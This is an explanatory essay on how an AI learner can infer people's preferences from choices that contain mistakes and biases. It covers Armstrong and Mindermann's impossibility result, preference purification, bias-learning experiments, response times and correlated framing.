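Annotators of preference data are hard to screen in the usual way because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, there is no correct label to check their answers against. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses items judged by several people to estimate the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. It reports that giving reliable annotators more weight in training made models more robust and better aligned. But this method could rate annotators as unreliable when they consistently hold a minority view. The experiments were also limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters.

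Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting data by their measures improves a reward model. A fair test would train one reward model on all the data, a second without the least consistent annotators, and a third with the same number of annotators removed at random. It would then compare the models on new choices, including close ones. If the researchers dropped the close pairs from the test too, accuracy would rise even if the model had learned nothing more about what people want.

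## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from their mistakes?

People make some mistakes consistently, so checking for inconsistent answers won't find them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. A learner watching them would record the same behaviour at each street. That behaviour alone doesn't rule out that the visitors like danger, although most people would attribute it to habit.

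### Three explanations for one order of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

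Suppose a man always orders tea when he could have coffee. At least three pairs of reward function and planner predict this.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes tea and always chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest reward |
| He likes coffee and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward |
| He doesn't care and orders tea anyway | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

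A system that tried to maximize a person's reward would bring them tea if they like tea and coffee if they like coffee. If they don't care, it could bring them whichever is cheaper.

Watching him for longer doesn't help. If he switches to coffee in summer, the learner can let the rewards depend on the season, and all three explanations will fit again. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They prove that even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is one line long, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour.

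Asking the man what he likes doesn't avoid the problem either, because answering is also behaviour. If he says he likes tea, the learner could conclude that he is bad at answering questions as well as at ordering drinks. To rule that out, it has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

The learner can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Suppose it knows that one drink is worth 1 to the man and the other −1, but not which is which. If it brings the wrong drink, he ends up 2 points worse off than with the right one. If it tosses a coin, he ends up 1 point worse off on average, whichever drink he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

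### When more data would help

Other ambiguities about rewards are easier to deal with. If a learner doubles every reward or adds 5 to each, the ranking of actions stays the same, so this does no harm. The learner may also have seen too few situations. A man who orders tea when tea and coffee both cost £2 might value tea at 10p more than coffee or £10 more, and raising the price of tea would narrow this down. If people always chose the best option, watching them in enough different situations would remove this second ambiguity, but it wouldn't show whether they do choose well.

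The Boltzmann choice model avoids the problem by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Its predictions for two drinks depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the utility gap, so a $\beta$ of 1 with tea worth 1 more than coffee predicts the same orders as a $\beta$ of −1 with coffee worth 1 more than tea. Researchers build in the assumption by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. Without it, they couldn't infer a ranking from people's choices.

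The assumption is usually sensible, but it doesn't come from the data, and it is wrong for the visitors to Britain. A learner that used a positive $\beta$ would infer that the visitors prefer looking left, and it would become more certain of this with every street they crossed.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the theory that a man likes coffee but always orders the wrong drink, even though that theory seems needlessly complicated. They measure the simplicity of a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

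1. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour. A program that describes the explanation therefore needs only a few more instructions to produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that program. For example, the planner that ignores rewards can copy it, with every reward set to zero.
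3. The explanation that most people would accept is longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

Suppose the shortest program for everything a person does has a million bits. Explanations like those in the table add 100 bits to it, and the sensible one adds 5,000. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Since all the explanations fit the behaviour equally well, each of the others would be $2^{4900}$ times as probable as the sensible one.

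An explanation of someone's behaviour can be short without attributing a goal to them. "Tries to win and looks ten moves ahead" is much shorter than a list of all Lee Sedol's Go moves, but the planner that ignores rewards can contain the same short program. It would still calculate which moves win, and the learner would record his reward for winning as zero.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner aims for low rewards instead of high ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two are similar in length when written as programs. Favouring shorter programs could still separate them, since a difference of only 20 bits would make one a million times more probable. But which one is shorter may depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

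The proof covers only part of the argument. Steps 1 and 2 require a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can do simple things such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation first.

Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the experiment in which students' Social Security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay. A full description of that bias would have to give its size for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolates than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A short rule that reliably separated mistakes from preferences would refute the conjecture, but nobody has found one.

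### Removing the mistakes from people's choices

Economists who want to measure people's welfare face much the same problem. One response, called preference purification, is to work out what a person would have chosen without errors and treat that as what they want. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

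Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a proposal for doctors choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about health risks, but the answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both distortions and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

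In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the doctor has assigned the extra weight on losses to the planner, but it could equally belong to the reward function. A patient may care more about avoiding a decline in health than about gaining an equal improvement, and the correction would then remove a real preference.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be.

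But these facts may not settle how much pleasure is worth giving up for better health. If they don't, SuperReasoner has no ranking of cake and fruit. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't find a rule of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. He could make up a ranking to be consistent, but that would be no reason to think Joe had it all along.

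This objection is more radical than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which is that behaviour doesn't identify the right way to separate preferences from mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that in cases like Joe's there may be no right way, because removing all the mistakes may leave nothing that ranks the cake against the fruit.

Some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and people who find the tariffs confusing often fail to pick the cheapest. We can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anyone's state of mind, but we have no such way to rank what a coffee mug is worth to someone. In one experiment, people who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. At least one figure seems distorted, but the experiment doesn't show which.

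*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is roughly how well people reason, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether their attitudes are coherent. The paper argues that an account based on structural rationality needs no inner agent. That would answer the psychological objection, but coherence isn't enough to identify one set of preferences. Someone who always valued the mug at $7.12 would be just as coherent as someone who always valued it at $3.12.

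### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel rank options by people's choices, without asking what desires lie behind them. Under their rule, X ranks above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the choice is framed. If one person had both of the median valuations for the mug, the rule would not rank the mug against any sum of money between the two.

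| Money offered | Choosing between mug and money | Selling the mug | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug above $2 |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
| $8 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | $8 above mug |

The two frames conflict for any amount between $3.12 and $7.12, so the rule gives no answer in that range. An assistant following it would refuse to sell the mug for $2 but would have no guidance about an offer of $5.

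The rule can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never ranks options in a circle. If tea ranked above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

Random errors are a serious problem for the rule. Someone who orders tea 73% of the time and coffee otherwise has only a 4% chance of ordering tea ten times in a row, and a single coffee removes the ranking. Given enough choices, a person who chooses by the Boltzmann model will pick every option over every other, and the rule will rank nothing. The rule can also give the wrong ranking, as it did for the shopper who visited only the first aisle and so never bought popcorn while crisps were in stock.

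Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. If cake at the front of the counter and cake at the back count as different options, Joe never contradicts himself. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature as part of the frame if it would change when someone else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option. The time at which Joe decides is part of the frame, because "chosen by Joe this afternoon" would no longer be true if a government official chose for him.

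Bernheim and Rangel would fill some of the gaps by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Suppose someone picks X after hearing a description of the options, but picks Y when part of the description is in writing and the room is dark. It makes sense to ignore the choice of Y. Researchers could likewise ignore how the visitors to Britain crossed the road when they weren't paying attention to the traffic, and go by how they crossed when they were. On this definition, a mistake is a choice made under such suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones.

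This uses information about eyesight, attention and memory, which researchers can gather without knowing what the person wants. But it doesn't help when people fully understand their options. In a study that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

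Some people would ignore the afternoon choice because hunger weakens self-control. Others would ignore the choice made after lunch because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like. Asking the workers which choice they would rather keep can't settle this, since their answer could also depend on how hungry they are at the time. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about people who choose one thing in advance and another in the moment. Asking such people beforehand which choice to respect only produces another choice made in advance.

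### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing this problem by giving the learner assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. For example, people who watched Lee Sedol lose assumed that a professional Go player wants to win.

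One such assumption would let a learner use evidence about how a person thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, think from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She makes the same call in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If researchers could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards and called because she was likely to win, they would conclude that she wanted the money.

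To infer what a poker player wants from her brain activity, researchers would need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents her opponent Bob's confidence. They could more easily watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. If she calls when she is sure to win, she probably wants the money, but that inference relies on the normative assumption that she is trying to get what she wants.

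Resource rationality would restrict the planner in another way, by allowing only errors that save time, memory or attention. It adds extra information about the limits of human thinking. It would exclude the explanation that the man who always orders tea likes coffee, since finding the worst drink takes as much thought as finding the best. But it wouldn't exclude the explanation that the visitors to Britain like looking left, because that explanation involves no errors.

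Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version in which people's biases made sense in the environments where humans evolved. They think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Learning people's mistakes from tasks with known goals

A learner could also study people's mistakes in situations where it already knows what they want. Suppose a traveller with a non-refundable ticket keeps arriving at the station ten minutes after his train has left. He obviously wants to catch it, so the learner infers that he underestimates his travel time by ten minutes. When he arrives ten minutes late for a film, the learner can infer that he wanted to see the beginning. A learner that assumed he plans well would conclude that he prefers to miss the beginning.

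*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated demonstrators. Each moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and the other five each had a different bias. One looked only a few steps ahead, one gave in to nearby temptations, one took long detours to avoid temptation, one underestimated the risk of slipping, and one overestimated it. The researchers also made a version of each of the six that chose with random error.

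The learner modelled the planner with a neural network. In one version of the experiment, it trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum possible reward the learner could collect by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred.

| How the learner modelled the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
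|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The learner that started from scratch predicted the demonstrators' moves best but recovered almost nothing of what they wanted. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, this learner predicted 72% of moves after the grid's walls changed, compared with 62% for the learner trained on known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, and testing a learner's predictions would not have revealed it.

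A learner that started from a perfect planner avoided most of the damage without ever seeing a known reward, but that starting point built in the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Knowing the rewards for some tasks added only about 3 percentage points.

The neural network also lost some reward because it could only approximate planning. For the demonstrator that planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses are much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, although their detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation did very well with most of the demonstrators that made no random errors, but it recovered less than 9% from two of those that did, and averaged only 72% overall.

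With real people, the method also requires that someone knows what they want in the training tasks and that they make the same kinds of mistakes in later tasks. The second requirement may not hold. In the experiments with bets, students seemed to weigh chances and prizes differently when choosing than when pricing, so a correction learned from their prices could make the learner interpret their choices less accurately. The first requirement is easiest to meet in games, exams and paid experiments. When someone is choosing a career or a medical treatment, their goal is usually what the learner is trying to find out.

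## How should a learner weigh an imperfect choice?

Once a learner has assumptions about how people choose, it can treat each choice as indirect evidence, meaning data that bear on a preference only through those assumptions. The calculation is Bayes' rule. For each preference a person might have, the learner multiplies two numbers: how probable that preference seemed beforehand, and how probable the observed choice would be if the person had it. The second number depends on what the person believed, how much they worked out and how someone presented the options. The learner seldom knows these, so it averages over the possibilities:

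$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{preference}) \times \sum_{b,c,f} P(b,c,f \mid \text{preference})\; P(\text{choice} \mid \text{preference}, b, c, f)$$

Here $b$ stands for the person's beliefs, $c$ for their computation and $f$ for the frame, such as the wording of the question.

After Lee Sedol picked three losing moves, the learner put the probability that he wanted to win at only 11%, because it assumed he could see where each move led. Suppose it instead allows a 50% chance, in each position, that the winning line was too long for him to calculate, in which case he picks each move half the time. Someone who wants to win then picks the losing move 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 27% of the time, and someone who wants to lose picks it about 73% of the time. Each losing move now multiplies the odds that he wants to lose by about 2.7 instead of 20. After three losing moves,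 the learner still puts the probability that he wants to win at 98%.

The more excuses a learner allows for, the less it learns from each choice. If it were certain that Lee couldn't calculate any of the three positions, it would learn nothing about his goal from his moves there. The 50% figure therefore matters a great deal, and the learner has to base it on other evidence, such as his play in other games.

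### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The main bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ time steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures impatience. A person with this bias may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Economists call people naive if they don't foresee such changes and sophisticated if they do.

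Suppose Alice is naive, with $k = 1$ per minute. A donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 12. One branch of the donut shop is four minutes away. The café is seven minutes away in another direction, and the route to it passes a second branch of the donut shop after five minutes.

| Where Alice is | Nearest donut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/5 = 1.2 | 12/8 = 1.5 |
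| At the door of the second branch | 6/1 = 6 | 12/3 = 4 |

She sets out for the café but eats a donut instead. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes an eight-minute route that avoids the second branch. At the start of that route, the café meal is worth 12/9 ≈ 1.33 to her, which is still more than the nearest donut is worth.

If Alice had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer branch. A learner that knows how impatient she is and what a donut is worth to her can infer that the café meal is worth between 9.6 and 18. If the meal were worth less, she would not have set out for the café, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second branch.

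But Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, or may like the second one better. When Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain a path like hers, the three most common explanations were also the three that scored highest in the model. Temptation scored lower than false beliefs and ordinary preferences because it explains the path only if the value of the café meal falls within a narrow range.

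In another test, a fictional person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. A learner that assumed only random error would infer a preference for donuts. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the judges' result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The match between the model and the judges also shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Because the diner was fictional, there was no real preference to check either answer against, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgment.

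The model also treats Alice's ranking before discounting as her preference and her impatience as a bias. Like other ways of separating preferences from mistakes, this assumption can't be justified by her behaviour alone.

People may also plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way into the bakery's courtyard is through an unlocked building, but she assumes all the buildings are locked, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant.

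Rane and colleagues simulated a walker like her in three mazes. In two of them, she could reach her favourite goal only by a shortcut she didn't know about, so she settled for the alternative. A learner that inferred only her rewards became confident that she preferred the alternative, because she had gone there more often. A learner that also inferred whether she knew about the shortcuts got her preference right, because she had gone to her favourite in the maze where she didn't need one. When 100 people judged the same paths, their answers were closer to the second learner's.

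### How far ahead people plan

The 50% chance that Lee couldn't calculate a position was invented for the example. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate such limits from behaviour. They model people as searching one step ahead, then two, then three, and stopping when they run out of time or patience. The learner jointly infers how many steps ahead each person searches and what they want. This takes little extra computing because a twenty-step search includes every shorter search, so one run gives predictions for all twenty lengths.

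Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated walkers, who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The learner recovered these distances almost perfectly. It correctly predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The researchers attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the exits, so a learner can work out how far ahead someone plans and still be wrong about where they want to go.

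The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that adjusts how much players rely on search. The inferred amount of search increased with a player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, which suggests that it measures something real about planning. But the researchers assumed that chess players want to win, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method can infer goals.

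Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, considered mistakes at three levels. A person may briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out a good plan clumsily. In one of their puzzles, a character wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first door without collecting the others and gets stuck at the second.

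Eighteen people watching this recognized that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the plan would fail. The model made the same inference. A Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards a yellow gem, because the character could now reach only that one. In a second puzzle, a character who wanted to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacked them as "paer". People and the full model still favoured "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

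Across all the examples, the full model's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 in one puzzle and 0.86 in the other. The Boltzmann model did about as well when the character only took a wrong step or had to undo one or two moves. So a learner may not need a detailed model of planning to interpret small mistakes that people quickly correct. It does need one when a mistake puts the person's goal out of reach, because their next actions then suggest the wrong goal.

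### When mistakes carry information

A perfectly patient Alice would have gone straight to the café whether the meal was worth 10 or 1,000 to her. By giving in to temptation, the real Alice showed that the meal was worth less than 18 to her. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect more generally in *Human irrationality* and found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias.

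In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic while a learner tries to work out which of four possible preferences she has. The preferences differ in how much she cares about speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing. When she planned three steps ahead, she merged normally unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she tried to overtake by leaving the road. On average, the learner gained about as much information from watching the three-step driver as it would from ruling out two of the four preferences.

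Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias in twenty small random worlds. For every kind except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses, they found at least one strength that made the simulated person more informative than a rational one. They picked the best strengths after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference harder. All the people in these tests were simulated, so nobody has shown that real people's biases are the informative ones.

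Uncertainty about the facts can help a learner too. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, discuss a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose treating a healthy patient costs $c$ and failing to treat a sick one costs $1-c$. If a patient has probability $q$ of having a heart attack, the expected cost is $c(1-q)$ with treatment and $(1-c)q$ without it. Treatment is the better choice when

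$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \quad \text{that is, when } q \ge c$$

A doctor who treats everyone whose risk is at least 10% therefore has $c = 0.1$ and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Researchers call working backwards from such decisions inverse decision theory. If every patient were obviously healthy or obviously having a heart attack, the learner could not infer $c$, because all doctors would make the same decisions.

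Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions the learner needs. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find the doctor's threshold to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have risks near the threshold, the learner needs about 740.

The method can also handle a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the learner knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, it can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. If it doesn't know what the doctor ignores, it needs more data, and some further mathematical conditions must hold.

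However, the method assumes that the doctor judges the risks correctly. Suppose the doctor instead overestimates small chances, as Enke and Graeber's participants tended to, so that a 10% risk feels like 26%. A doctor who starts treating at 10% then has $c = 0.26$ and considers a missed heart attack only about three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but the learner would infer that the doctor considers it nine times as bad.

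### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model for people with some other bias can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour and keeps its original guess. For example, a short-sighted walker may head for a small reward nearby because a much larger one is too far away for them to take into account. A learner using the Boltzmann model will infer that the walker considered both rewards and didn't mind missing the larger one.

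More encouragingly, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. In Alice's case, a learner that assumes she is half as impatient as she really is will infer that the café meal is worth between 9 and 12. If it assumes she is twice as impatient, it will infer between 10 and 30. Both ranges correctly put the café above the donut, although the first is too narrow and the second too wide.

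Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion. They proved that it is possible to construct a small bias that makes the error in the inferred rewards arbitrarily large. But they also found conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reliably helps.

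The effect of a small error on the tea drinker's inferred preference depends on how often he orders tea. If he orders it 99% of the time, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ implies a utility gap of 4.6 between tea and coffee. If habit then leads him to order tea every time, the best-fitting gap grows without limit, although his behaviour has changed by only one percentage point. Near an even split, the same change would move the gap by just 0.04. A learner should therefore be wary of strong conclusions about how much someone prefers an option they nearly always choose.

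Mistakes about what people believe can cause especially large losses in long tasks. Rane and colleagues give an upper bound on the loss that is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. The bound describes the worst case, and the usual loss could be much smaller.

### What response times add

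If people decide by accumulating evidence, close choices take longer, so a quick answer may indicate a strong preference. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a formula that combines choices with response times. Count each order of tea as +1 and each coffee as −1, average these scores, and divide by the average time taken. If $P$ is the probability of ordering tea and $T$ the average time, the result is

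$$\frac{2P-1}{T} = \frac{v}{a}$$

where $v$ is how fast the evidence for tea builds up and $a$ is how much evidence the person waits for before ordering.

This helps separate the strength of a preference from the reliability of the person, which choices alone don't do. Suppose two customers have the same taste for tea, with a true utility gap of 1, but one waits for twice as much evidence before choosing.

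| | Hurried customer | Careful customer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders tea | 73% | 88% |
| Average time | 0.92 | 3.05 |
| Utility gap implied by choices alone | 1 | 2 |
| Average score divided by average time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The last two rows multiplied together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The careful customer's preference looks twice as strong as the hurried one's when estimated from choices alone, but half as strong when estimated from the formula alone. Multiplying the two figures removes the effect of caution and gives both customers the same result, as long as their evidence is equally noisy.

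Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help predict choices, using records of 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. Chance then decided which snack from the chosen pair each person got. After seeing 16 choices from people it had not been trained on, a language model predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy when given response times and 63.1% without them. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind can't fully adapt to new people from their choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network. A learner that fits the Boltzmann model directly can estimate utility gaps from how often people choose each option.

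Response times have been less useful for rating chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. It ranks them only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, because some people are slower than others. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one using 61–83% as much data.

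The method performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several other qualities and justify their answers, which also took time. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength improved the score on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the number of annotators, out of four, who agreed improved it by 3 points. But agreement isn't the same as strength, since four people can all slightly prefer the same answer.

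A slow response can mean that the text was long, or that the person was careful or was interrupted. It can also come from someone who cares a great deal about the outcome and has strong reasons on both sides, like the woman with two job offers. Fast responses are ambiguous too, because an annotator who clicks without reading will be faster than one with a firm opinion. Response times are therefore most useful in short, uniform tasks, where the learner can compare a person's times with each other and check the fastest answers for carelessness.

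### Ten answers that count as one

A learner also has to decide how much evidence several choices provide together. Suppose an assistant tries to learn whether a user prefers long or short answers by asking her ten times, and she picks the long one every time. If someone who prefers long answers picks them 75% of the time, and someone who prefers short answers picks long ones 25% of the time, each pick favours "prefers long" by 3 to 1.

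If the ten picks are independent, the learner multiplies the ten 3-to-1 ratios and gets 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. But suppose the assistant asked "Which answer is more thorough?" every time, and this wording guaranteed that once she picked the long answer, she would pick it the other nine times. The ten picks are then only as much evidence as one, so the odds are 3 to 1.

The learner usually won't know which of these happened. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the wording fixed all the picks, whatever she prefers, the calculation is:

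$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.25^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 5$$

A 10% chance of a shared frame reduces the odds in favour of a preference for long answers from 59,049 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and even a 1% chance reduces them to about 25 to 1. Someone who prefers short answers would almost never pick ten long ones independently, so if she did pick ten, a shared frame would be by far the most likely explanation. Asking more questions with the same wording barely helps. In the 1% case, the odds can never rise above 300 to 1, however many picks she makes, and they fall back towards 3 to 1 as the run gets longer, because a longer unbroken run is stronger evidence of a shared frame.

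Changing the wording helps much more. If the assistant uses two unrelated wordings, each of which determines five picks, and all ten picks agree, the odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. With ten unrelated wordings, the odds return to 59,049 to 1. If the two wordings produce opposite picks, the odds are even, but the learner has found out that the wording matters. The wordings have to be unrelated, since "Which is more thorough?" and "Which is more complete?" would probably push her in the same direction.

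### What data to collect

A learner that records only the chosen option has to guess the other inputs to Bayes' rule. Developers can replace some of those guesses with data, starting with records of how each question was worded, how the options were ordered, and whether people chose, rated or priced them. They should vary these features at random, so that how a question is asked doesn't depend on what the person answering it wants.

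A learner can repeat questions to help decide how much weight to give each answer. Suppose a person's errors are independent. If they give the same answer to a repeated question 62.5% of the time, each answer has a 75% chance of matching their usual one, which gives the 3 to 1 odds in the example. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, the odds are about 18 to 1. Some of the repeats should use new wording, because the same wording can sway a person the same way each time and make them look more reliable than they are.

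Asking people for their reasons can rule out some explanations. If Alice says she didn't know about the nearer donut shop, temptation is less likely to explain her path. But people can fluently justify choices they never made, so the learner should treat a stated reason as imperfect evidence, like the choice itself. Questions about what people knew are probably safer than questions about why they acted, because developers can sometimes check the answers, for example by finding out whether Alice had ever visited the nearer shop.

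Confidence ratings are easy to collect, and Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more doubt also gave less consistent answers. The learner can give doubtful answers less weight, after repeating some questions to check that people who say they are 90% sure really are more consistent than people who say 60%. Confidence ratings won't reveal a shared frame, though, because someone may feel sure of an answer that the wording produced.

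Repeating and rewording questions leaves fewer for new topics. If a learner uses its first forty questions to ask one person about ten pairs of options, in two wordings, twice each, it gives up the chance to ask about thirty other pairs. This is probably still the better use of those questions, because what the learner finds out about the person's reliability helps it weigh every later answer.

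## How should a learner represent and act on missing rankings?

A learner that weighs every answer sensibly can still make mistakes if it cannot represent a missing ranking. The woman with two job offers considers any weight on pay between 0.3 and 0.7 reasonable. A learner could describe her preferences in at least three ways.

- A single reward function uses one weight, such as 0.5. The charity's offer (A) and the bank's (B) then both score 6, so the learner treats her as indifferent.
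- A probability distribution over reward functions treats her weight as a fact that the learner doesn't know yet. The learner might consider every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely.
- A set of reward functions keeps the whole range and singles out no weight. The learner concludes that she prefers one job only if that job scores higher at every weight.

If the learner has to pick a job immediately, the distribution works much like the single function, because only the average weight matters. A and B both average 6, so if the charity improves its offer slightly, the learner will recommend it, even though she is still torn.

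Asking her has a different value under the distribution than under the single function. If the learner knew her exact weight, it would always pick the better job for that weight, and the average score would rise from 6 to 6.4. So it should ask if answering would take less than 0.4 points' worth of her time and trouble. But if she has no exact weight, the learner would be asking about something that doesn't exist.

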